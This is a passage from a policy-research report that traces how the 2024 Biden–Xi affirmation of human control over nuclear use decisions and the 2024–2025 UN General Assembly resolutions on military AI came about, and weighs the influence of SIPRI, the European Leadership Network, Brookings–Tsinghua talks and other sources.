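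The British strategy is the text most likely to have been influenced by research on AI. It came first, it names AI, and it discusses how AI could both help and harm strategic stability, as SIPRI had done at length. The American review cannot explain the British wording, which is quite different. But the European Leadership Network's own survey of British thinking dates the government's serious interest in AI to the mid-2010s, well before either institute made its recommendation. The British drafters could have taken the idea of human control from NSCAI, SIPRI or the ministry's own advisers, or from the rule that only the prime minister can authorize a launch.

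## What brought the United States and China to the 2024 affirmation?

The sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 began as an American proposal. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested in June 2023 that nuclear powers keep a human in the loop, and he later said that negotiating the sentence with China took about a year. It is harder to explain why China accepted. The outside effort most likely to have helped is a series of talks between American and Chinese experts, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run with Tsinghua University since 2019. The evidence that SIPRI or the ELN helped is weaker. The clearest link between either of them and the American side is the State Department's grant for Saltini's study.

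### The clause that American officials deleted

In February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the State Department published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of non-binding principles for other governments to endorse. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes one of them, that states should keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States was now asking every state to accept, in almost the same words, what three governments had promised for themselves in July 2022.

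*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, reports that at first no other country publicly signed the declaration. American officials revised the text, and the new version had no nuclear clause. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The number soon passed 50.

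Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said at the United Nations on 13 November that her department had removed the clause "so that it did not become a stumbling block" for states that might otherwise endorse the declaration. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* also quotes her as saying that many governments had welcomed the statement, but that AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion.

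The deletion is poor evidence of how many governments opposed human control, because Jenkins did not name those that objected and their reasons may have differed. Lawfare takes the deletion as a sign that China was not alone in its caution about nuclear automation, which is possible. But the clause also called nuclear use a "sovereign decision", and states that want to abolish nuclear weapons may not have wanted to sign a text that seemed to accept their use. Austria, a leading supporter of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, was chairing one of the declaration's working groups by April 2024.

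It is slightly better evidence about the reach of the two institutes. More than half of the states that endorsed the declaration were European. If SIPRI and the ELN had built strong support for a human-control pledge among European governments, American officials would have had less reason to fear that the clause would deter states from endorsing the declaration. But the objections may have come from outside Europe, and Jenkins said that many states liked the clause.

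### The failed attempt at Woodside

Sullivan, who would later negotiate the Lima sentence, publicly proposed human control five months before Saltini recommended that American officials discuss it with China and Russia. In a June 2023 speech on arms control, he suggested that the nuclear powers could make an accident less likely by keeping a person involved in the "command, control and deployment" of their weapons, according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

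American and Chinese arms control officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023, for the first time in several years. Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart said in an interview, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (Kimball and Giacomo, 2024), that the United States had proposed steps as modest as notifying each other of missile tests. China had not taken up these proposals, had offered none of its own, and had left many American questions unanswered. Stewart's account of the meeting does not mention AI, but it shows how little progress the two governments were making on nuclear risks of any kind.

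Biden and Xi met nine days later in Woodside, California. Shortly before the meeting, the South China Morning Post reported from unnamed sources that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads, but they made no such pledge. According to the New York Times report that Lawfare quotes, they also did not set up formal talks on the subject, and Biden's aides said that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. The presidents agreed, however, that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI in general.

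Lawfare suggests two reasons for the failure. The two governments had hardly ever discussed military AI directly, so even a non-binding statement was ambitious. China may also have distrusted the offer because it came from the United States, which had already made the promise and so was conceding nothing. Psychologists call it reactive devaluation when a proposal seems worth less because an adversary made it. Sullivan has since made a similar point in the newspaper report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), where he says that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap".

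### Geneva and the public appeals

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) does not list either country's defence ministry among the participating agencies or mention nuclear weapons.

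American participants remember the day as a disappointment. The four participants who spoke to the newspaper in 2026 said that the Chinese delegation had treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and had soon turned to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, likewise writes that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls (McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). Both accounts are one-sided, and McGuire was arguing for tighter controls when he gave his. But they agree with the official statements that nothing about nuclear weapons came out of Geneva.

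The sentence probably came from another channel. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions in passing that the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. If that group drafted or discussed the sentence, its membership and papers would be the best place to look for outside influence. Sullivan's talks with Wang Yi are the other obvious place to look.

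American officials were also pressing China in public. Earlier in May, Paul Dean, a senior State Department official for arms control, told reporters that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control and that France and Britain had done the same. The Japan Times quotes him as saying Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that Chhabra said in the summer that every country should sign up to the principle, and that the White House had disclosed China's refusal.

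Dean worked for the State Department bureau that, under an earlier name, had paid for Saltini's study. He made his appeal six months after her report came out, and like her he wanted both China and Russia to be clearer. This is the strongest evidence linking the ELN to American diplomacy before Lima, but it is weak. The US commission on AI (NSCAI) had advised the government in March 2021 to press both countries for such statements, and Sullivan had been asking since June 2023. Dean would probably have said much the same even if the bureau had never funded the study.

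### China's refusal in Seoul

China had another chance to accept the principle at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024. The summit's Blueprint for Action restored the clause that American officials had deleted the year before. About 60 of the roughly 100 countries there endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not (Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024)). The organizers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

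The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not respond when reporters asked why. China might have objected to the nuclear clause, to some other part of a long document, or to a process that Western governments and their partners had started and excluded Russia from. Its refusal therefore does not prove that it rejected human control in September and changed its mind by November.

### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control" of "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said that military AI should be developed "in a prudent and responsible manner".

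China published two accounts of the meeting. The foreign ministry's official readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), matches the American wording on nuclear weapons, except that it says the presidents "stressed" the need rather than "affirmed" it. It also omits the sentence on military AI. A few hours later the ministry's spokesperson gave a fuller version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed" and includes the sentence on military AI. The two governments had evidently agreed on the text in advance.

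In all three accounts, the nuclear sentence appears in a passage about AI but does not mention AI itself. The presidents affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves room for AI in warning, planning and communications. Some reports suggest a broader commitment, such as the 2026 newspaper report, which describes an accord to exclude AI from nuclear command and control. Sullivan told reporters that it was an agreement, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the presidents' mutual declaration was not a formal agreement.

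The Lima wording is narrower than most of what the American government had asked for before:

| Date | Who proposed or adopted it | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | SIPRI | the "nuclear launch decision" |
| March 2021 | NSCAI | the authorization of nuclear use |
| July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
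| February 2023 | US draft declaration | the same actions |
| June 2023 | Sullivan | "command, control and deployment" |
| April 2024 | Brookings and Tsinghua experts, as Brookings reported | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| September 2024 | Seoul summit | the same actions as in July 2022 |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The official texts before Lima cover the steps around the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence and the experts' texts of 2020 and 2024 cover only the decision itself. The negotiators may have borrowed from an expert text. More likely, they cut a broad proposal down to the part that China would accept, and this matched what experts had reached by looking for the least controversial version of the idea.

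### What the American negotiators have said

Sullivan told reporters after the meeting that he saw a longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not believe that anybody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He said the two countries needed to start somewhere, and that human control was a straightforward proposition to start with. By this account, human control was partly a way to get China to talk about nuclear risk and AI at all.

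A reporter asked how China's position had changed since it declined to sign in Seoul. Sullivan said he could not speak for the Chinese government. Pressed again, he said the two countries did not have this agreement at Woodside but had it now.

After leaving office, Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement may look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit" but took more than a year to negotiate. He says it took so long because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would visibly break with Russia by agreeing. In a PBS interview, he said the negotiation took nearly a year. The Lima meeting came a year and a day after the Woodside summit, so the two figures differ mainly in whether the negotiation began before or after Woodside. The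 press reports from before Woodside suggest that it had already begun.

Sullivan also praises the unofficial talks between the two countries' experts as valuable, but he names no institute and adds that they are no substitute for talks between governments. McGuire does not mention expert talks, and neither man credits SIPRI or the ELN. This is only weak evidence against influence, because officials seldom say where their ideas came from. But Sullivan was writing to encourage more engagement with China and had a reason to praise anyone who had helped, so his silence about particular institutes is slightly stronger evidence than a drafter's silence would be.

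### Why China might have accepted

All of this testimony is American. It explains well enough why the United States wanted the sentence, but China's change of position most needs explaining.

China gave up very little by agreeing to the sentence, which may partly explain why it agreed. Its nuclear command is highly centralized, and Chinese experts had been telling foreigners for years that people should make the final decision. Before the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, called human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" (Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). McGuire makes a similar point from inside the government. He writes that nuclear use is probably "a class of one" because there is no other military capability for which the two countries would willingly give up the advantages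 of AI. But China would have given up just as little at Woodside, where it did not agree, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The narrower wording may have helped bring about the agreement. A promise about "all actions critical to informing" a decision could have restricted how China used AI in early warning, when American officials believed China was building the capacity to launch on warning of an attack. The Lima sentence did not restrict that use of AI. If the proposal at Woodside was the broad one, as press reports suggest, the Americans got their agreement by asking for less, but nobody has published the text proposed in 2023.

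The sentence was also close to what China had already said about AI weapons in general. In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons. In it, China urged all countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly and to keep the relevant weapons under human control. To agree to the Lima sentence, China only had to apply this principle explicitly to nuclear weapons.

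The Lima text may contain a trace of that paper. The words "prudent and responsible" appear in the second half of the passage in both the American account and the Chinese spokesperson's. This was China's standard language on military AI. The United States had requested the preceding sentence, so each side seems to have gotten a sentence it wanted. The phrase is a stronger textual link than any between the Lima accounts and the European institutes, because it is a little unusual and China had been repeating it for three years.

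Timing probably mattered as well. Biden had two months left in office, and both governments wanted a calm handover to Donald Trump. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stressed the two presidents' progress and the need for a smooth transition. Leaders at such a summit need something to announce, and the affirmation was a good candidate because neither side expected to change its forces as a result. According to Sullivan, Xi and Wang Yi accepted that some cooperation on AI was necessary but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. That would explain why they were content to wait a year and then agree to something small.

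The affirmation did not lead to more official talks for some time. Sullivan says he urged the incoming administration to continue the dialogue, but that it did not seem interested. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the governments held no further official AI dialogue for more than two years after Geneva, until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start one.

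### The Brookings and Tsinghua talks

Among people outside government, the American and Chinese experts who had discussed human control in private have the strongest claim to have influenced the Lima sentence. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held their first meeting on AI and national security in October 2019. By January 2025 they had held eleven, in third countries or online. The Berggruen Institute and the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation funded the meetings.

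Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, explained their purpose in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of an online event. He and his colleagues had noticed that useful rules on nuclear weapons tended to appear first between the two superpowers and then spread to other states. They hoped to repeat this with AI by starting with the two leading countries in the field. Xiao Qian of CISS said the Chinese side wanted a channel of communication. According to Xiao, the idea for the dialogue came up at a forum in Beijing in July 2019, when Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

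By April 2024 the two teams had reached an understanding that humans must stay in control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The American side reported this in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* seven months before Lima, so Brookings did not invent the match with the affirmation afterwards. According to the commentary, both teams had worked discreetly, in part to give their governments the confidence to deal with each other directly. Around the same time, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* advised the governments to look for early successes, such as a common understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions.

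Brookings has openly claimed some of the credit. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said at the January 2025 event that human control had been an area of agreement in the talks and that he was proud to see the presidents endorse it. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, saying that five years of these discussions laid the groundwork for the decision. Forrest made the strongest claim, saying at the same event that the progress on human control "came from the publication of a common glossary" of AI terms, which the two teams had released in August 2024.

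Forrest's version is hard to believe. The teams had agreed on the nuclear principle months before they released the glossary, and Sullivan had been negotiating since at least the previous November. The first six terms the teams discussed, in Munich in February 2024, were about unmanned and autonomous weapons, not nuclear command. Forrest was a funder describing the results of his own gift, and he may have given generous credit to the people who did the work.

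Kahl's more careful version is plausible, but the influence may have run in the other direction. He was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy when the department published its 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop, so he already knew the principle when he joined the dialogue. He may have carried American policy into the talks, where Chinese experts could consider it without committing their government.

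If so, the talks could still have mattered a good deal. NSCAI noted in 2021 that Chinese participants in unofficial talks were hesitant to say that Beijing would commit to human control over nuclear use. By April 2024, Brookings could report publicly that the Chinese team shared the principle. A Chinese official deciding whether the proposal was a trap would have had reason to ask people at Tsinghua, who had been hearing Americans explain it for years. No public record shows that anyone did ask, but research could plausibly have helped in this way to bring about China's agreement, which American policy alone does not explain.

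People in similar talks describe much the same mechanism. A participant in a series that met in Thailand in May 2024 told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the Woodside agenda without unofficial talks, because officials had to become comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). Former officials could "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and the American team met Pentagon staff before the trip. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had opposed AI in nuclear command in 2019, was a member. This is good evidence that the group had access to officials. But the participant spoke anonymously about his or her own project, and claimed only to have helped put AI in general on the agenda. The group had worked mainly on definitions, autonomous weapons and testing.

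### Other people who gave the same advice

By 2024 many people were recommending human control over nuclear use to Washington and Beijing. The best connected was probably Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who met Xi in Beijing in July 2023. That October he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Biden and Xi should talk to each other about the dangers of AI. But publicly they called only for talks on AI risk in general, and Sullivan had made the nuclear proposal four months earlier. They are therefore more likely to have influenced Xi's willingness to talk than what the affirmation said.

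A week after the Geneva talks, Harjani (2024), writing from Singapore in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, suggested that the next round take up human control over nuclear weapons. In August the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted calls for the five NPT powers to discuss AI in nuclear command. In Europe, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group ran another expert channel, which had brought together non-government experts from all five countries, including China, since 2021. The experts discussed AI in nuclear command in December 2023 and again the following June (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *P5 Experts Roundtable*, 2024). The process also included consultations with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface*.

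Any one institute's advice was unlikely to be decisive because so many people were recommending the same thing. If neither SIPRI nor the ELN had recommended it, officials in Washington and Beijing would still have heard the idea from several other sources.

### The case for SIPRI and the ELN

The best case for SIPRI's influence concerns China, since it had held a workshop there and employed China specialists, including Lora Saalman and Fei Su. The United States had already settled its policy, so anyone who affected the outcome after 2022 most likely did so by making the idea more acceptable in Beijing. The Lima sentence is also closer to SIPRI's 2020 recommendation that states maintain human control over the launch decision than to the July 2022 wording.

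The resemblance is real, but it does not make SIPRI a likelier influence than the others. The Brookings commentary of April 2024 uses the presidents' exact words, "decision to use nuclear weapons", is four years more recent, and describes an understanding that Chinese experts shared. Participants in SIPRI's workshops were already uneasy about automating nuclear command, so the institute seems to have recorded Chinese agreement more than it created it. That record could still have helped an American diplomat judge whether China might agree, but by 2023 the diplomat could have asked Kahl instead.

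SIPRI's research could have reached the negotiation through a participant in the Beijing workshop who later advised Wang Yi or sat on the 2024 working group on nuclear command. Without the participants' names, this remains possible but unsupported.

On 13 November 2023, a year before the Lima affirmation, Saltini presented her ELN study, which advised Washington to talk to Beijing about human control. The Woodside summit was two days away, and newspapers were already reporting that the two presidents might make a pledge. The study therefore cannot have given American officials the idea of raising the matter with China.

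The study could have helped American negotiators during the year that followed. Its survey of Chinese experts found support for human control, which would have encouraged a negotiator who had just been turned down. However, the bureau that had the survey was not making progress with China. When Kimball and Giacomo interviewed its head, Stewart, in April 2024, she was still waiting for China to schedule a second round of arms control talks. Sullivan's and Wang Yi's staffs were handling the sentence on nuclear weapons, and it is not known whether the study reached the White House.

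## Did the research reach the UN General Assembly's debates on military AI?

SIPRI's and the ELN's research may have informed individual diplomats at the United Nations, but the official texts on military AI show no clear trace of it. Influence should be easier to find at the UN than in a nuclear strategy, because delegations speak in public and governments publish their submissions. In these documents, states mostly quote one another. Pakistan credited other governments' pledges, and so did the sponsors of the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command.

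### From the First Committee to the Assembly

All 193 member states sit on the First Committee, which meets for several weeks each autumn. Delegations begin with general statements, then discuss one subject at a time, then vote on draft resolutions. One or more governments sponsor each draft and usually revise it in consultations to win votes. A delegation can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph and can explain its own vote. In 2025 members requested 160 votes on drafts or parts of drafts, according to the United Nations.

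The committee recommends the drafts it approves to the full UN General Assembly, where the same states vote again, usually in December. Disarmament resolutions are not legally binding, even when the Assembly "demands" something. Sponsors give their reasons and cite earlier documents in the preamble, then make their requests in the numbered paragraphs that follow. They could cite a think tank's report in the preamble, but they normally cite treaties, UN documents and government statements, so a report's absence is weak evidence against its influence.

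Researchers can also reach delegates in person. On 21 October 2025, about ten days before the votes on nuclear weapons, the committee heard a panel of independent experts and senior officials, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 11th plenary meeting* (2025). A researcher who spoke on such a panel, or at a side event during the session, could have influenced a delegation even if no resolution's text showed it. SIPRI already knew this audience from the events it held in New York and Geneva for its 2020 report.

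### The first resolution on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, led the first resolution. It grew out of those summits, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain*. The draft resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (UN General Assembly, 2024), had 22 sponsors, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) lists the questions behind it: who is responsible when AI makes a mistake, whether anyone can trust AI with life-and-death decisions, and how to keep it from causing an arms race.

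The First Committee approved the draft resolution on military AI on 6 November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and the United Nations lists no other nuclear-armed state as opposing or abstaining. The UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, and to report back.

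The General Assembly first discussed military uses of AI in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Before then, it had passed several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI, while smaller groups of states discussed military uses outside the UN. Two governments brought the subject to the Assembly from a process they had run. SIPRI or the ELN might have contributed to that process, but nothing links either of them to the draft resolution.

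### Who wrote to the Secretary-General

UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* on 5 June 2025. He summarized states' views in its 66 paragraphs, added his own conclusions, and attached the submissions his office had received by 11 April. Thirty-one states and the European Union had replied, including seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and the United States.

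The resolution had also invited contributions from civil society, scientists, industry and others. Eighteen arrived by the deadline, including one from Microsoft and one from a youth network, but none came from SIPRI or the ELN. The table compares SIPRI and the ELN with other organizations that work on the subject, including the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

| Organization | Mentions in the 66 paragraphs | Submission by the deadline? |
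|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | 0 | No |
| ELN | 0 | No |
| UNIDIR | 1, as an organizer of events | Yes |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | 1, as an invited contributor | Yes |
| Stop Killer Robots and groups linked to it | 0 | Yes, four |

The low numbers in the middle column are unsurprising because Guterres was summarizing governments' views and cited hardly any outside work. Neither of the two mentions is a citation of research. States' own submissions would be a better place to look, because a government that had relied on a SIPRI report could have named it there without diplomatic consequences.

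The missing submissions are slightly more informative. An institute whose research was influencing the debate might still not have bothered to write in, say with probability 0.6. If its research was not influencing the debate, the probability might be 0.85. With starting odds of influence of 1:4, these illustrative figures give:

1/4 × 0.6/0.85 ≈ 0.18, or about 1:6

The chance of influence falls from 20% to about 15%. It doesn't fall further because researchers can brief diplomats without writing to the Secretary-General, and because the UN's disarmament office posts late submissions separately on its website.

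UNIDIR had a much more direct role than SIPRI or the ELN. It wrote a briefing note to contribute to the Secretary-General's report and to support states, and some states told Guterres that they had taken part in UNIDIR's activities. A diplomat new to the subject who wanted a neutral introduction in early 2025 would probably have found UNIDIR's note most easily. SIPRI and the ELN could have reached the same diplomat, but they would have had to compete with a note that a UN body had written to support states.

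The campaign groups had different priorities. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control endorsed the submission of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition to which it belongs. Its own submission, as Nolan (2025) explains, went into more detail about AI-enabled targeting, which is mainly a problem of conventional war. A specialist institute with a proposal on nuclear command would have had less competition.

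In his conclusions, Guterres called on every nuclear-armed state to accept that "humans, not machines" should decide on nuclear use. SIPRI had recommended much the same in 2020. But several states had raised the issue in their replies, and his summary refers to the promise that "certain nuclear-weapon States" had already made about informing and executing nuclear decisions. He could therefore have based his appeal on government sources alone.

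### Pakistan's model and Russia's objections

In its reply, Pakistan came closest to saying where its position came from. In a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, it endorsed human control of nuclear weapons and observed that "some states have publicly committed to retaining meaningful human control" over decisions on their use. Pakistan also said AI was poised to transform warfare "fundamentally" and warned of significant risks to peace.

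Pakistan's stated model was the conduct of other governments. The previous September, it had endorsed the REAIM Blueprint, which contains the three-power formula, and Pakistan's phrase "nuclear weapons employment decisions" resembles that formula. Pakistan therefore had a documented government source for both the principle and most of the wording, leaving little to attribute to the institutes. Still, governments might prefer to cite other states even when they got an idea from researchers, since a state's example carries more weight in a diplomatic document.

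The exception is the word "meaningful", which Pakistan attributed to the pledges although none of the main ones up to 2024 contains it. SIPRI and the ELN had both used it, but so had many diplomats, and Pakistan's officials could have added it out of habit.

In comments of December 2024, Russia objected to "meaningful human control" as legally undefined. It also opposed putting "forms and degree of human involvement", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and terms such as "predictability" and "explainability" into international agreements. But it said that the human who decides to use force is responsible for that decision.

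The objection to "explainability" matters most for the ELN, because Saltini's proposed moratorium depends on how well people can understand a model's reasoning. A state that won't accept the term in an agreement is unlikely to accept a test based on it. Guterres reported, without naming countries, that some states had warned him that "meaningful human control" could hamper legitimate research or unduly restrict military AI. A sponsor hoping for wide support in the Assembly therefore had good reason to avoid the researchers' terms, whether or not it had read their work.

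### The two votes of 2025

In autumn 2025 the First Committee approved two resolutions on military AI. South Korea and the Netherlands again led the general one, now resolution 80/58, Lee reports in *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*. Its main new request was for a three-day meeting in 2026 where states could exchange views, with the UN's disarmament office summarizing the discussion for the Assembly.

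The United States had sponsored the 2024 text, but it voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), the American delegation said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. The most obvious reason for the reversal is the change of administration in Washington. Any effect that research had on the American vote was too small to prevent the reversal.

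The second resolution, 80/23, was the Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command. Mexico led it, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025). All six belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Their governments already had close ties to abolition campaigners, who are at least as likely as SIPRI or the ELN to have interested them in the subject.

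The UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI in these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to carry out those policies and report voluntarily to international forums on how they were doing so, and called for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

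| Resolution | Led by | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | General Assembly | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239, on military AI | Netherlands, South Korea | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5, 24 December 2024 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored it; North Korea and Russia opposed it |
| 80/58, on military AI | South Korea, Netherlands | 166–5–5 | Adopted in December 2025 | Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it in committee |
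| 80/23, on nuclear command | Mexico and five others | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44, 1 December 2025 | All the nuclear-weapon states opposed it or abstained; the United States voted against |

Published accounts of the vote on resolution 80/23 differ. The James Martin Center gives 118 to 9 as the committee's vote, but the UN General Assembly records that as the full Assembly's vote. Klare gives 115 to 8 for the committee and dates both of the committee's votes to 6 November. But several delegations were already explaining on 3 November how they had voted on the nuclear command text, so the committee had probably approved it on 31 October with other nuclear drafts.

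### How delegations explained themselves

France spoke for the three Western nuclear powers on 31 October. Its *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), which covers the nuclear drafts together, describes the NPT as the foundation for a world without nuclear weapons. The American delegation referred to this statement three days later but did not discuss AI in its own speech. The delegation blamed China and Russia for the lack of progress on disarmament and said the obstacle was not a shortage of conferences, working groups or joint statements. It also asked for votes on recurring nuclear resolutions every two or three years instead of every year.

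These governments had already promised human control, so they probably did not oppose the principle. The resolution went further than their promises by covering whole command systems and asking states to publish how they put the principle into practice. Governments that keep the details of nuclear command secret could object to both. They may also have disliked instructions from states that reject nuclear deterrence. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, published by the Indian think tank ORF, also describes a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states in the vote.

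Countries without nuclear weapons explained their votes on the resolution in more detail. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt thanked Mexico for its consultations but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament and risk reduction. The nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. Egypt, Japan and Switzerland, the three delegations that discussed the text at length, did not cite SIPRI, the ELN or any other institute.

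Switzerland's criticism is the most directly relevant to the research. Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it did not account for what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. It also abstained on a preamble paragraph about technical failures, arguing that the sponsors had confused the risks of any digital system with those particular to AI by mentioning "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion".

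SIPRI and the ELN had studied these questions for years. Saltini's framework, for example, distinguishes the properties of an AI model from the importance of its job in nuclear command. If the sponsors had relied heavily on her study, they would probably have avoided at least the second criticism. The sponsors might have removed technical detail during the consultations, but the losses Egypt described concerned disarmament and risk reduction. Comparing Mexico's first draft with the final text would help to settle this, and any notes from the consultations would help more.

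### Arguments, vocabulary or background?

The sponsors of resolution 80/23 cited resolution 79/239, the final document of the Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, the Biden–Xi affirmation, and the commitment of France and the United Kingdom in the preamble. The United States had made that last commitment jointly with them in 2022, but the sponsors did not credit the United States for it. They cited no research, which is only weak evidence against influence because preambles do not normally cite research. The preamble's references to earlier pledges do make it certain that the resolution drew on them.

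The institutes could still have supplied arguments. Saltini's 2023 study and SIPRI's 2024 background paper both appeared early enough to inform this text, which shares several of their concerns. The Assembly worried about intruders, biased data and "hallucinations", the false answers that AI models give. It also worried about "shortened action and response windows", which participants in the ELN's 2021 workshops had discussed.

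But the sponsors could more easily have taken most of the points in Mexico's text from a summary that Guterres published nearly five months before the vote. In it, states warned of technical malfunctions, cyberattacks, biased algorithms, people trusting machines too much, and less time for decisions. They also suggested common understandings on terminology and confidence-building measures, both of which appear in the resolution's requests. The summary also has a counterpart to the preamble's hopeful passage about using AI to verify disarmament. Austria, El Salvador and Mexico had all written to Guterres for the summary, so at least half of the sponsors knew about it.

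Of these risks, "hallucinations" is the clearest case that the summary doesn't cover. Both institutes had written about false answers from language models, but by 2025 anyone who used a chatbot could have known the word, so it is weak evidence of their influence.

The request that states publish their policies is closer to SIPRI's thinking, as Boulanin and colleagues had asked for such openness in 2020. But the American commission on AI had also recommended public statements, and several governments had made them by 2025. Mexico could have arrived at this request by looking at which states had made a pledge.

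The Assembly's resolution uses little of the researchers' vocabulary. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" rather than "meaningful human control". "Oversight" might allow a looser arrangement in which a person only supervises, an ambiguity that the Vienna panel on Saltini's report had discussed. Russia's objections are enough to explain why "meaningful" was left out, but Russia opposed the resolution anyway.

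The evidence therefore shows, at most, that the research was background to the debates. Reports by SIPRI and the ELN were part of a public discussion that delegates could draw on, and some probably did. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by SIPRI's Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how the subject spread across UN forums in 2025, including the Secretary-General's first report on it. That record is useful to a diplomat new to the subject, but it was written after the decisions it describes.

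### The language that failed at the NPT conference

Early drafts of the outcome document for the 2026 NPT Review Conference included a passage on AI in nuclear command. InDepthNews reports that only Russia opposed the passage and that it was missing from the later text. ICAN France said the references in the last draft had been weakened but not removed. The two accounts may refer to different drafts or passages. Reaching Critical Will, a civil society group that monitored the conference, complained that the document read as though the nuclear-armed states had written it.

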